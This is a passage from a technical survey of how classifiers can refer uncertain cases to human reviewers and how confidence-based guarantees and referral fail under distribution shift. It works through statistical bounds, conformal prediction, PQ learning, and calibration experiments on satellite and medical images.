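An operator can limit the error rate without knowing the true probabilities. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, start from a trained network, any confidence score, a target error rate and a small probability $\delta$ that the guarantee may fail. Their method runs a binary search for a threshold on $m$ labelled calibration cases. At each threshold it counts the accepted cases, $n$, and the errors among them, $e$, and solves for $b$ in

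$$\sum_{j=0}^{e} \binom{n}{j}\, b^j (1-b)^{n-j} = \frac{\delta}{\lceil \log_2 m \rceil}$$

The left-hand side is the probability of seeing $e$ or fewer errors if the true rate is $b$. If the true rate were above $b$, seeing so few errors would be very unlikely. Dividing $\delta$ by the number of thresholds tried corrects for the added chance that one of them looks good by luck. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the selective risk at the chosen threshold is no higher than $b$.

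On CIFAR-10, with a target of 1%, the system automated 78.6% of the test images and got 0.92% of those wrong. On the harder CIFAR-100, with a target of 2%, it automated only 21%. The test error rates stayed below the reported bounds in every experiment, but those bounds look too tight, although this doesn't affect the theorem. For CIFAR-10, the reported figures imply about 31 errors among 3,900 accepted calibration images. At the stated $\delta$ of 0.001, the formula gives a bound of about 1.5% for those figures, while the paper lists 0.99%.

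The binomial formula assumes that accepted cases are independent and all have the same chance of error. The bound therefore holds for future cases only if they come from the same distribution as the calibration cases. Otherwise, their chance of error can be anything. In the earlier example with 10,000 cases, the figures from before the shift give a bound of about 1.5% at the same $\delta$, but selective risk after the shift was 12%.

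Conformal prediction offers another kind of guarantee by returning a set of labels that contains the true one with a chosen probability, say 95%. In the simplest version, the operator takes 999 labelled calibration cases and gives each a score of 1 minus the probability the model assigned to its true label. The 950th smallest score becomes the cut-off $q$. For a new case, the set contains every label whose probability is at least $1-q$. If $q$ is 0.7, the film with probabilities 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042 gets the single label "effusion", and the system can act on it. A film with probabilities 0.55, 0.40 and 0.05 gets two labels and goes to a reviewer.

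The proof assumes that the new case and the calibration cases are exchangeable, which means that shuffling them would not change their joint distribution. The new case's score is then equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking, so it falls among the lowest 950 with a probability of 95%. At a second hospital where the network is less accurate, high scores are more common, and the true label can be missing from far more than 5% of the sets.

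Even without a shift, the 95% guarantee applies to all cases together. If half of them get a single label and are therefore automated, all the failures could be in that half, and the error rate among automated cases could reach 10%.

### Reweighting old cases to resemble new ones

If only the mix of inputs has changed, calibration cases can still be useful after importance weighting. The operator gives each old case a weight equal to the ratio of its frequency in the new setting to its frequency in the old one:

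$$w(x) = \frac{q(x)}{p(x)}, \qquad \text{new error rate} = \sum_x p(x)\,w(x)\,e(x)$$

Here $p$ and $q$ are the old and new input distributions, and $e(x)$ is the chance of error on input $x$. Suppose a calibration set has 900 films from an old scanner, with 2% errors, and 100 from a new scanner, with 20% errors. The overall error rate is 3.8%. For a hospital that uses the two scanners equally, weighting each old-scanner film by 0.56 and each new-scanner film by 5 gives the correct estimate, 11%. Similar weights can adjust the conformal cut-off, and weights based on labels can correct for a change in prevalence.

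The estimate becomes unstable as the overlap shrinks. If only 10 of the 1,000 films came from the new scanner, each would have a weight of 50, and one extra error among them would raise the estimate by five percentage points. If none did, $p(x)$ would be zero for half the hospital's films and the ratio would be undefined. The old films would give the same estimate whether the network read every new film correctly or got them all wrong. Weighting also can't correct for a change in the labelling rule, because it assumes that $e(x)$ stays the same.

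This is why guarantees for covariate shift often assume that every kind of new input also occurred in the old data, as Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues note in *Beyond Perturbations* (2020). Fisch and colleagues took a more practical approach, altering training images in many ways and training a second model to recognise when the classifier's probabilities were unreliable. Calibration errors among accepted cases fell, including under kinds of alteration held back from training, but they state that success on a new kind of shift is "not guaranteed".

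### Average accuracy can rise while a subgroup's falls

A guarantee on the average error rate provides little assurance about any particular group of cases. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, tested this on five datasets, including the X-ray and hair-colour tasks described earlier. They divided each dataset by label and by an attribute that models tend to use as a shortcut, then tracked accuracy in the lowest-accuracy group as the threshold rose. Average accuracy improved on all five datasets.

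| Dataset | Examples | Task | Shortcut | Accuracy of the worst group as referrals increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 202,599 photographs | Hair colour | Gender | Falls |
| Waterbirds | 11,788 photographs | Waterbird or landbird | Background | Mixed |
| CheXpert-device | 156,848 X-rays | Pleural effusion | Support device | Mixed |
| CivilComments | 448,000 comments | Toxicity | Mention of Christianity | Mixed |
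| MultiNLI | 412,349 sentence pairs | Whether one sentence implies the other | Negation words | Rises slowly |

On MultiNLI, referring half of all cases raised the worst group's accuracy from 65% to 75%, but it raised the next-worst group's accuracy from 77% to 95%. The researchers also compared each system with a hypothetical system that made the same numbers of right and wrong automatic decisions but spread them over the groups at random. The real systems did substantially worse on the worst group.

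Their explanation uses the margin, which is the confidence with a plus sign for right predictions and a minus sign for wrong ones. With two labels they measure confidence as $\frac{1}{2}\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the probability of the predicted label, so that a coin-flip prediction has a margin of 0. A threshold $\tau$ refers every case with a margin between $-\tau$ and $\tau$. If $F$ is the cumulative distribution of margins in a group, the accuracy of its automated cases is

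$$A(\tau) = \frac{1-F(\tau)}{F(-\tau) + 1 - F(\tau)}$$

Jones and colleagues proved that, for a symmetric and left-log-concave distribution, raising the threshold never lowers accuracy if the accuracy without referrals is at least 50%, and never raises it if the accuracy without referrals is below 50%. Left-log-concavity, which bell curves satisfy, requires the logarithm of $F$ to be concave to the left of the mean. Roughly, the left tail must thin out fast enough that a group doesn't have an unusual number of extremely confident errors.

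Suppose that 90% of cases have margins in a bell curve centred on 1, and the other 10% have margins in a bell curve centred on −0.5, both with a standard deviation of 1. Without referrals, accuracy is 84% in the large group, 31% in the small one and 79% overall. With a threshold of $\tau = 1$, equivalent to a softmax confidence of 0.88, overall accuracy among the automated cases rises to 90%, but accuracy in the small group falls to 18%. This is because referral removes most of the small group's correct predictions from the automated cases but leaves many of its errors.

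If the small group then grows from 10% to 50% of cases, selective risk at the same threshold rises from 10% to 37%, although the classifier treats each case as before. A calibration set with the old mix does not show this increase.

The theorem doesn't cover every result in the table. On Waterbirds and CheXpert-device, the worst group's accuracy started above 50%, but its margins were skewed towards confident errors, and its accuracy rose and then fell as more cases were referred. Training to minimise the worst group's loss instead of the average loss made the margins more similar across groups, and referral then helped every group. This training requires someone to identify the groups in advance and label them in the training data.

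### Limits on learning to recognise unfamiliar cases

An operator could instead use an out-of-distribution (OOD) detector to refer every case that looks unlike the training data. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) examines whether an algorithm can learn to detect such cases when it sees only familiar examples. The paper defines the task as learnable if the detector approaches the best one available as the training set grows, at a single guaranteed rate for every combination of familiar and unfamiliar data in a given family.

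If the family includes every possible combination, no algorithm can meet this standard, because familiar and unfamiliar data may overlap. Suppose familiar cases are spread evenly between 0 and 1. In one hospital, all unfamiliar cases fall between 0.9 and 1, and in another, between 0 and 0.1. The best detector flags a different end of the range in each hospital, but the training data are identical, so an algorithm can't determine which end to flag, however many familiar cases it is trained on.

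Fang and colleagues also proved that learning is impossible in some settings without overlap. For detectors built from fully connected neural networks, learning without overlap is possible only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, since each pixel has a limited number of values, but there are so many possible images that the result guarantees little for a training set of realistic size. Their more encouraging results apply to narrower families of data, such as images whose content and style differ clearly from the familiar ones. They conclude that nobody should expect one detector to work everywhere.

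Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, consider this theory too pessimistic because detectors work reasonably well in practice. They distinguish uniform learning, in which one sample size must be enough for the whole family, from non-uniform learning, in which the size needed can vary. Several negative results become positive under the non-uniform standard. But an operator who doesn't know what kind of unfamiliar data will arrive may be unable to tell whether the training set is large enough.

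### Guarantees from unlabelled new cases

Goldwasser and colleagues avoid these limits by giving the algorithm more information. In their framework, PQ learning, it receives labelled cases from the old distribution $P$ and unlabelled cases from the new distribution $Q$, which can be anything at all. It then returns a classifier and a set of inputs on which the classifier may act. With high probability, the result must satisfy

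$$\text{referral rate on } P + \text{silent failures on } Q \le \epsilon$$

with silent failures counted as a share of all new cases. The algorithm doesn't have to decide which cases are unfamiliar. It only has to refer those for which the training data leave the answer open.

The algorithm, Rejectron, first trains an ordinary classifier. It then searches for a second classifier that agrees with the first on all the training cases but disagrees with it on many of the new ones. It refers every input on which the two disagree and repeats the search on the rest, until no candidate disagrees with the first classifier on more than a share $\epsilon$ of the new cases. The true labelling rule is one of the candidates, because it fits all the training data. When the search stops, the first classifier's unreferred errors therefore make up at most a share $\epsilon$ of the new cases that Rejectron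 examined. Few future cases of the old kind go to review, because every second classifier agreed with the first on the training cases.

For example, suppose a disease is present when a blood measurement lies in some unknown interval. The training data contain sick patients between 4 and 6 and healthy ones below 2 and above 9. The intervals from 4 to 6 and from 4 to 8.5 both fit these data. If many new patients measure between 7 and 8, Rejectron detects that the two intervals classify them differently and refers them. It does not refer patients in this range if there are hardly any of them.

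A confidence score calculated one case at a time can't do this, because it takes no account of how common a case has become. The researchers showed the difference by training on handwritten lower-case letters and testing on two mixtures. In the first, half the letters were capitals, and an existing selective classifier did well, with an error rate of 0.8% after referring 46% of cases. In the second, half were near-copies of letters that a classifier had misread, and the same method had an error rate of 77%. A simplified version of the researchers' own algorithm, which trained a model to tell old cases from new ones, kept both errors and referrals of familiar letters low on each mixture, but it lacks the full theoretical guarantee.

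PQ learning requires the labelling rule to stay the same, so its guarantee no longer holds if the definition of a disease changes. The true rule must also belong to the class of rules that the algorithm searches, and must fit the data without error. If the best rule in the class has an error rate of $\eta$, no method can guarantee that both silent failures and referrals of familiar cases stay below $\sqrt{\eta/8}$, which is about 3.5% when $\eta$ is 1%. This would be a serious restriction if the X-rays were ambiguous.

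The guarantee also requires a great deal of data. With $n$ labelled old cases and $n$ unlabelled new ones, silent failures are at most $2\epsilon^*$ and referrals on old data at most $\epsilon^*$, where

$$\epsilon^* = \sqrt{\frac{8d \ln 2n}{n}} + \frac{8\ln(16/\delta)}{n}$$

In this formula $d$ is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the class of rules is, and not Chow's referral cost. It equals 10 for rules that draw a flat boundary through nine measurements. With 100,000 cases of each kind and $\delta = 0.05$, the guarantee allows silent failures of up to 20% and referrals of up to 10%. With a million of each, these limits fall to about 7% and 3.4%. Neural networks are far more flexible, so the formula gives no useful figure for them at these sample sizes. Better mathematics can't remove most of these errors and referrals, because Goldwasser and colleagues proved that on some problems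 they can't shrink faster than $\sqrt{d/n}$. Without a shift, errors can shrink roughly as $d/n$.

The referral rate on new data can exceed the rate on old data by as much as the total variation distance between $P$ and $Q$. When $P$ and $Q$ don't overlap, this distance is 1, so the system may refer every new case. That would prevent silent failures, but the hospital would need enough reviewers to read every case.

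The search takes at most $1/\epsilon$ rounds, but each round also requires a classifier with the fewest possible errors on a specially built dataset, and ordinary neural-network training isn't guaranteed to find one. And the algorithm needs a batch of new cases before it can choose which to refer. A hospital that reports films one at a time has no such batch at the start of a shift, although it could run the method each night and recall suspicious decisions.

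*Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) extends the approach to sequences of decisions, such as those of a self-driving car. The learner stops when policies that fit the training demonstrations differ on what to do next. If the expert it imitates doesn't always make the same choice in the same situation, the number of labelled examples needed can grow as $1/\epsilon^3$ even for a single decision, where $\epsilon$ is the permitted error. Halving the permitted error then takes eight times as many examples, compared with about four times for a consistent expert.

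## Experiments that alter images and measure what happens to confidence

No mathematical guarantee covers every change in the data, so researchers also alter test images and measure how confidence changes. They train a classifier on clean images, then damage the test images in steps, for example by adding more and more blur. A moderately blurred photograph of a dog still shows a dog, so the original labels stay valid. With these labels, the researchers can calculate the accuracy at each step, the gap between confidence and accuracy, and the share of errors that referral would catch, which an operator normally can't do.

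### An early benchmark, deep ensembles and dropout

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, compared several confidence methods on altered images from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They applied 16 kinds of damage at five intensities, which gave 80 altered versions of each test set. The methods included ordinary softmax confidence, temperature scaling, and methods that combine many predictions for the same image.

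A deep ensemble consists of several networks that researchers train separately, each from a different random starting point. With $M$ networks, the ensemble's probability for label $k$ is the average

$$\bar{p}_k = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} p_k^{(m)}$$

Suppose five networks read an X-ray from a new scanner, and each gives its top label a probability of 0.95 and the other two labels 0.025 each. If the top label is effusion for three networks and pneumonia for two, the ensemble's confidence in effusion is only 0.58, and the X-ray goes to a radiologist. If all five make the same mistake, the confidence stays at 0.95. An ensemble therefore helps only with errors its members disagree on.

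Dropout switches off a random selection of a network's units at each training step. Monte Carlo dropout keeps doing this after training, runs each image through the network many times and averages the varied predictions. In their image tests, Ovadia and colleagues used 128 runs per image for Monte Carlo dropout and ten networks per ensemble. Monte Carlo dropout requires storing only one network, but both methods multiply the computation needed for each prediction.

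The table gives the expected calibration error (ECE) of four methods across the altered test sets.

| | Softmax | Temperature scaling | Monte Carlo dropout | Deep ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, median | 0.127 | 0.049 | 0.034 | 0.037 |
| CIFAR-10, upper quartile | 0.288 | 0.180 | 0.174 | 0.110 |
| ImageNet, median | 0.102 | 0.072 | 0.043 | 0.032 |
| ImageNet, upper quartile | 0.164 | 0.129 | 0.109 | 0.053 |

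Temperature scaling fitted to clean images worked well on lightly damaged ones but left large errors on more heavily damaged ones. Ensembles held up best under heavy damage. A single network with twice as many filters did no better than a normal one, so size alone doesn't explain the ensembles' advantage. An ensemble of five networks gave most of the benefit of a larger one.

Results were less favourable on other kinds of data. When the researchers randomly replaced category values in records of online adverts, median expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.097 for softmax, 0.113 after temperature scaling and 0.100 for an ensemble. For DNA sequences, the test mixed the ten classes of bacteria used in training with 60 new ones. Ensembles did best, but fewer than 65% of their predictions with a confidence of 0.9 or more were right. A system that accepted those predictions without human review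 would have had a selective risk above 35%.

### Satellite images under cloud, noise and blur

In August 2026, Lehmann and colleagues published a similar experiment on satellite and aerial images that also measured the benefit of referral. They tested 16 encoders, which are networks that turn an image into a list of features. Users often leave an encoder frozen after its initial training and train only a small classifier, called a head, on its features. Eight encoders were trained on satellite or aerial images and seven on ordinary photographs, while one used random filters as a baseline. The researchers trained a linear head for each encoder on four classification datasets with 10 to 45 classes. They also searched 152 earlier papers on satellite models and found none that reported a calibration measure.

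The test images were damaged in three ways, each at five severities. Synthetic cloud and shadow covered from about 20% to 100% of an image, sensor noise imitated a poor detector, and motion blur smeared the image horizontally.

| Damage | Average accuracy | ECE, satellite encoders | ECE, photograph encoders |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Blur, severity 3 | 66% | 0.17 | 0.07 |
| Blur, severity 5 | 47% | 0.33 | 0.19 |
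| Cloud, severity 3 | 34% | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| Cloud, severity 5 | 15% | 0.56 | 0.39 |
| Noise, severity 3 | 15% | 0.69 | 0.43 |
| Noise, severity 5 | 8% | 0.74 | 0.55 |

Nearly all of this miscalibration was overconfidence. Under the heaviest cloud, ECE averaged about 0.50 across the 16 encoders. Average confidence had fallen to at most about 0.65, since the gap between average confidence and accuracy can't exceed ECE, but accuracy had fallen much further. The two groups of encoders performed about equally well on clean images, yet the satellite encoders had the higher ECE at every severity of every kind of damage. The same difference appeared when the encoders labeled individual pixels. From clean images to the heaviest blur, ECE rose by a factor of 4.8 for the satellite encoders and 3.5 for the others.

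Calibration on clean images was a poor predictor of calibration under cloud. Swin-Tiny, a small network trained on photographs, had the highest ECE of all 16 encoders on clean images, 0.064. Under cloud of severity 3 it had the lowest, 0.09, so an operator who chose the best-calibrated encoder on clean images would have ruled it out.

### What referral could still catch

Lehmann and colleagues counted the images whose features the damage had moved more than the median distance and whose predictions were wrong despite confidence above 0.9. These made up 9.9% of test images on average, with 14% for satellite encoders and 6% for photograph encoders. Only half of the images can have moved more than the median distance, so about one in five of that half was a confident error. The count leaves out confident errors in the other half, so with a routing threshold of 0.9, at least 9.9% of all cases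 would have been errors that never reached a reviewer.

They then referred the 10% of images with the lowest confidence and compared accuracy on the remaining 90% with overall accuracy. The gain shrank to about zero as the damage increased and became slightly negative for a few encoders. Part of this decline occurs because the largest possible gain falls with overall accuracy. If overall accuracy is $a$ and every referred image is an error, accuracy on the rest is $a/0.9$, a gain of $a/9$. That is 9.3 percentage points at an accuracy of 84%, but only 1.7 points at 15%.

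Excess AURC is better evidence that the ranking itself got worse. It is the system's AURC minus the AURC of a perfect ordering with the same number of errors. It averaged 0.038 on clean images, 0.187 under cloud of severity 3 and 0.201 under the heaviest cloud. These figures also depend on accuracy, so a comparison with random referral is useful. A random ordering has an AURC of $1-a$ and a perfect one has $(1-a) + a\ln a$, which gives

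$$\text{excess AURC of a random ordering} = -a \ln a$$

At the average accuracies in the table, this is 0.15 on clean images, 0.37 at severity 3 and 0.28 at severity 5. The measured values are about 26%, 51% and 71% of those values, respectively. These percentages are approximate, and probably a little low, because accuracy differed between encoders and datasets.

Confidence therefore lost much, but not all, of its value for routing. The researchers conclude that referral can't get around confident errors, which is fair for an operator whose reviewers can take only a tenth of the images. With more reviewers, choosing which images to refer by confidence would still have worked better than choosing at random. But at 34% accuracy, an operator would have to refer 66% of the images to avoid silent failures, even if every wrong answer had lower confidence than every right one. Most operators would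 do better to switch the classifier off.

### Three attempted remedies

Temperature scaling had almost no effect under shift. Lehmann and colleagues fitted the temperature on 400 clean images, as an operator without damaged examples would have to. Under cloud of severity 3, average ECE went from 0.400 to 0.403 for satellite encoders and from 0.241 to 0.251 for photograph encoders. Swin-Tiny's ECE rose by 0.069, which cut its advantage over the average photograph encoder from about 0.15 to 0.09.

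Ensembles helped a little under the same cloud. They lowered ECE for 11 of the 15 encoders, and average ECE across all 15 fell by 0.024 from about 0.33. For one satellite encoder, Prithvi, an ensemble lowered ECE at severity 3 but raised it at severity 5. This test of ensembles was narrower than the one in 2019 because the five members were separate heads using the same frozen features. If cloud distorted those features, every member received the same distorted information. The ten separately trained networks in the 2019 test could differ more in their predictions.

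The third remedy replaced the linear head with a Gaussian process, whose uncertainty can grow with distance from the training examples. Accuracy stayed similar. ECE fell by roughly half under heavy cloud but tripled on clean images, from about 0.036 to 0.108. The researchers' first version gave unstable results, so the method needed careful tuning. Calibration and ranking are separate, so the lower ECE under heavy cloud doesn't establish that the new head would route errors better.

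### Features that barely move

Lehmann and colleagues also investigated why the satellite encoders were more overconfident. They used centred kernel alignment, which compares how a set of images is arranged in feature space before and after damage. A score of 1 means the arrangement is unchanged, and a score close to 0 means nothing of it remains. The average was 0.82 for satellite encoders and 0.61 for photograph encoders. They hypothesised that if damage barely changes the features, the head's logits and confidence barely change either, an explanation that resembles feature collapse.

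The score doesn't measure movement that all images share. If cloud shifted the features of every image by the same amount in the same direction, the score would stay at 1, even if the shift carried many images across a boundary between classes. This may explain how accuracy could collapse while the features appeared stable.

The evidence is correlational. The researchers ranked 15 encoders by this stability and by how much their ECE had risen, once for each severity of each kind of damage. The correlation was positive all 15 times, with a median of 0.39, and statistically significant six times. But the same encoders appeared in every comparison, so the 15 results aren't independent. The two groups also differed in size, design and training method. Training on photographs often includes artificially blurred or recoloured copies, so some of the damage may have been more familiar to those encoders.

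Panopticon, a satellite encoder built to accept images from any sensor, doesn't fit the pattern. Its features were stable, with a score of 0.79, but only 3% of its test images met the three conditions for a confident error, the lowest share of any encoder. Stable features alone are evidently not enough to cause overconfidence. Panopticon's varied training may explain its low share, although the researchers didn't test this.

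### Scores designed for shifted data

Some researchers keep the classifier and change only the score. Liang and colleagues proposed the margin, the gap between the two highest logits. Unlike softmax confidence, it ranks cases in the same order at any temperature. In the earlier example, the films with logits 10, 9, 0 and 10, 8, 8 swapped ranks. Their margins are 1 and 2, and dividing all the logits by the same number preserves that order.

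A test of the margin on EVA, a large image model, used a mixture of clean and moderately damaged ImageNet images. Averaged over coverage levels up to 10%, selective risk was 0.24% with the margin and 4.52% with softmax confidence. The figures on clean images alone were already 0.16% and 3.20%, so the margin mainly corrected a fault in how softmax ranked this model's predictions, rather than a problem caused by the damage.

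The margin's advantage over softmax disappeared on two natural shifts. On wildlife photographs that included cameras at new locations, both scores had an AURC of about 10%, and softmax did better at low coverage (1.38% against 1.84%). The two scores also performed nearly equally on Amazon reviews that included new reviewers. In an artificial example with four classes, the margin lost its advantage at high coverage once heavy perturbation had mixed the classes.

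Heng and Soh (2025), in *Know When to Abstain*, began with a theoretical question: what would the best possible score be? Their answer is a likelihood ratio,

$$s(x) = \frac{p_c(x)}{p_w(x)}$$

where $p_c(x)$ is how common an input like $x$ is among the cases the classifier gets right, and $p_w(x)$ how common it is among those it gets wrong. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result in statistics, implies that referring the cases with the lowest ratio is optimal. No other rule that refers the same share of correct predictions lets fewer errors through.

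Nobody knows the two distributions, so Heng and Soh estimate the ratio from labelled training images. They separate the images the classifier got right from those it got wrong, and compare a new image's features with both groups. One version uses distances to the nearest images in each group:

$$s(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\log v_i \;-\; \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\log u_i$$

Here $u_i$ is the distance to the $i$-th nearest correctly classified image, $v_i$ is the distance to the $i$-th nearest misclassified one, and $k$ was usually 25. An image at a distance of 2 from its neighbours in the first group and 4 from those in the second scores $\log 2$, or 0.69. A new image closer to the second group than to the first gets a negative score. For CLIP, a model that matches images with text, the researchers got their best results by adding this score to the margin. For EVA, adding a version based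 on distances to class averages to the margin worked slightly better, and on Amazon reviews that version did best combined with softmax confidence.

The table shows AURC as a percentage for CLIP and for a language model that classifies the reviews. The altered test sets also contain the original cases.

| Test set | Softmax | Margin | Margin plus nearest-neighbour score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, clean | 9.1 | 4.8 | 4.0 |
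| ImageNet with sketches | 12.3 | 6.8 | 6.1 |
| ImageNet with severe damage | 15.1 | 12.6 | 11.3 |
| Amazon reviews, original | 12.2 | 12.4 | 12.0 |
| Amazon reviews with new reviewers | 13.9 | 14.1 | 13.8 |

The combined score was the best of these three in every row, but its advantage over softmax on the reviews was tiny. It also needs labelled training data, and with 0.1% of the ImageNet labels it did no better than the margin alone. The lemma's optimality guarantee holds only if the two distributions describe the new data, and distributions estimated from training images may not do so after a shift.

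When AURC is rescaled so that 0 means a perfect ordering and 1 a random one, CLIP's softmax confidence scored 0.54 on clean images and 0.33 on the mixture with severe damage. By this measure the ranking improved, and the original AURC rose only because there were more errors. The satellite experiment had the opposite result. The test sets probably explain part of the difference. In a mixture, giving damaged images lower confidence than clean ones improves the score. That was not possible in the satellite experiment, where Lehmann and colleagues damaged every image in a test set to the same degree. A hospital could face either situation. A few badly exposed films among good ones would resemble the mixture, while a new scanner that changes every film would resemble the satellite test.

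Neither of the new scores determines where to put the threshold. Liang and colleagues leave that question to later work. They compare scores across all possible thresholds on labelled test data, which an operator doesn't have once the data has shifted.

### What simulated damage leaves out

Blur, noise and cloud change an image but not its correct label, so experiments with them can't show what happens when a disease becomes more common, when a hospital changes its definition of a disease, or when patients without chest drains start to arrive.

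The severities are also arbitrary. Lehmann and colleagues tuned the cloud and noise separately to each dataset or sensor. Nobody knows how often severity 3 would occur in a working system, so the 9.9% figure doesn't estimate how often deployed satellite systems fail silently. At the highest severity, cloud covers the whole image. A human reviewer might not be able to identify the land either, and an operator would probably discard such images before classification. The experiment also kept every encoder frozen, so fully retrained networks might behave differently.

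Real changes can have much milder effects than simulated ones. Lehmann and colleagues report that EarthShift, a 2026 benchmark, tested eight satellite models on new regions, sensors and time periods, and their performance fell by roughly 15 to 20 percent. Under simulated cloud, average accuracy fell from 84% to 15%. EarthShift measured only accuracy, so its results don't show whether confidence also fell.

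## Tests of confidence-based referral in medical imaging

Testing on images from different hospitals is more realistic than testing on images with simulated damage, because patients, equipment and labelling can all change at once. Many of these tests use photographs of the retina to detect diabetic retinopathy, a complication of diabetes that can lead to blindness. Most of the photographs in a typical collection show no sight-threatening disease, so a clinic could save a lot of work by automating the clear cases.

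### Retinal photographs

For *Leveraging uncertainty information from deep neural networks for disease detection* (2017), Leibig, Allken and colleagues trained a network on 35,126 graded eye photographs and tested it on another 53,576 from the same collection. They ran the network repeatedly on each photograph using Monte Carlo dropout and measured uncertainty as the spread of the resulting disease probabilities. The network correctly classified one healthy eye, with an average probability of 0.36 and a spread of 0.14. It wrongly classified another photograph as diseased, with an average of 0.68 and a spread of 0.27.

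Without referral, accuracy was about 87%. When the researchers referred the most uncertain 20% of the photographs, accuracy on the rest rose to at least 90%. Out of every 100 photographs, about 13 were misclassified, and at most 8 of those were not referred. Referral therefore caught at least 5 errors, while referring 20% at random would have caught between 2 and 3.

Referral also helped on Messidor, a separate collection of 1,200 photographs. The AUROC for detecting moderate or worse disease rose from 0.955 on all the photographs to 0.978 after the most uncertain 30% had gone to review. Leibig and colleagues reported that ordinary softmax confidence didn't give such consistent improvements.

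Band, Rudner and colleagues (2022) ran harder tests in *Benchmarking Bayesian Deep Learning on Diabetic Retinopathy Detection Tasks*. In one, the training photographs showed moderate disease at worst, and the test photographs showed severe disease. Accuracy rose steadily as more photographs were referred. Monte Carlo dropout made no errors on the remaining photographs once about half were referred, while a plain network had to refer nearly 20 percentage points more to achieve this. Severe disease often shows stronger versions of the signs of moderate disease, so this shift tends to strengthen the evidence for the correct label. But the plain network still missed some severe cases with very low uncertainty, so those cases would never have been referred to a doctor.

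In the other test, the researchers trained networks on photographs from the United States and tested them on 2,929 photographs from India, which came from different patients and cameras. The table shows accuracy on the photographs that were not referred. The ensemble had three networks. Mean-field variational inference learns a range of plausible values for each of a network's weights instead of a single value.

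| | US, none referred | US, 50% referred | US, 70% referred | India, none referred | India, 50% referred | India, 70% referred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 88.6% | 95.9% | 96.5% | 86.2% | 87.6% | 85.4% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 90.9% | 97.4% | 98.1% | 86.8% | 88.1% | 88.2% |
| Deep ensemble | 90.3% | 97.2% | 97.9% | 87.5% | 92.4% | 90.1% |
| Mean-field variational inference | 85.7% | 94.5% | 95.9% | 84.1% | 92.1% | 92.7% |

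On the US photographs, the plain network's most confident 30% of predictions contained only 9% of its errors. On the Indian photographs, the most confident 30% contained 32% of the errors, slightly more than a random 30% would. Doctors would have reviewed the other 2,050 Indian photographs but missed about 130 errors among the 879 automated cases.

The usual test of a diagnostic model, its AUROC across all photographs, would have missed this. The plain network's AUROC for detecting disease was higher in India (0.922) than in the US (0.874). But on the Indian photographs that remained after referral, it fell to 0.801 when 50% had been referred and to 0.554 when 70% had. Accuracy barely changed, so the network had probably given most of the remaining photographs the same label with near-certainty. It would then have had little basis for ranking the sick patients among them above the healthy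 ones.

The US results were also a poor guide to which method would work in India. Of the four methods in the table, Monte Carlo dropout was the best on US photographs and variational inference the worst. In India, however, variational inference gave the highest accuracy when 70% of cases were referred. But variational inference did badly under the change in severity, making many errors with low uncertainty. A workshop paper on retinopathy detection, *Avoiding Catastrophic Referral Failures In Medical Images Under Domain Shift* (2023), also found that referral failed on shifted data, including for Bayesian networks.

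### Comparisons of confidence scores

In *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification*, Bernhardt, De Sousa Ribeiro and Glocker (2022) found that none of the scores they tested was consistently better than softmax confidence at separating errors from correct predictions. They compared nine scores on six datasets: tissue slides, kidney cells, abdominal CT scans, chest X-rays, breast ultrasound and retinal photographs. The scores included Monte Carlo dropout, ensembles and TrustScore, which compares an image's distance to the predicted class with its distance to the nearest other class.

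The result shows that a method developed to recognise unfamiliar images, or to improve calibration, may not find errors on familiar ones. It doesn't show that softmax is good enough for a new hospital, because most of these tests involved no deliberate shift between training and test images. The result also casts doubt on the earlier conclusion that softmax was unsuitable for referral. The two studies measured different things. Leibig and colleagues tracked how well the network detected disease in the photographs left after referral, while Bernhardt and colleagues directly tested whether errors received lower confidence.

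Bungert and colleagues then added distribution shifts. They damaged images with blur, noise, distortion and brightness changes, and held back images from particular hospitals or laboratory batches and images of particular varieties of disease. The table gives AURC for softmax confidence as a percentage.

| Images | No shift | Damaged images | New source | New varieties of disease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
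| Chest X-rays | 15.3 | 18.6 | 23.1 | – |
| Skin lesions | 0.544 | 0.913 | 0.799 | 49.3 |
| Fluorescent cells | 13.3 | 55.6 | 32.4 | – |
| Lung nodules | 6.69 | 8.18 | – | 12.1 |

For chest X-rays without a shift, the AURC of 15.3% means about 15 errors per 100 automated cases, averaged over all coverage levels. This value could come from a classifier with 85% accuracy and a random ranking, or from one with 50% accuracy and a perfect ranking. The rise to 23.1% on X-rays from a new source could reflect more errors, a worse ranking or both.

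The skin-lesion figures depend partly on class balance. Suppose 2% of lesions are malignant and a classifier calls every lesion benign, with random confidence. Its AURC is 2%, although it misses every cancer. On a test set where half the lesions are malignant, the same classifier has an AURC of 50%. Collections of skin photographs usually contain far more benign lesions than malignant ones, so an AURC of 0.544% is less impressive than it looks.

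The held-back group contained only two types of lesion: benign ones resembling keratoses (scaly or warty growths) and actinic keratoses, which the researchers counted as malignant. Its class balance may differ from that of the other lesions, so the ninetyfold rise to 49.3% can't be attributed entirely to unfamiliar appearance. But a system with an AURC of 49.3% on a two-class task is unusable, because always choosing the more common label, with random confidence, would give at most 50%.

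The other scores didn't solve the problem. On the unfamiliar skin lesions, the best AURC was 45.5%, from a method by DeVries and Taylor that trains a network to estimate its own confidence. On unfamiliar lung nodules, the same method had the worst AURC of the nine, 20.2%, compared with 12.1% for softmax. Averaging softmax over Monte Carlo dropout runs was the best choice overall, but the gain was small. On X-rays from a new source, it lowered AURC from 23.1% to 22.1%.

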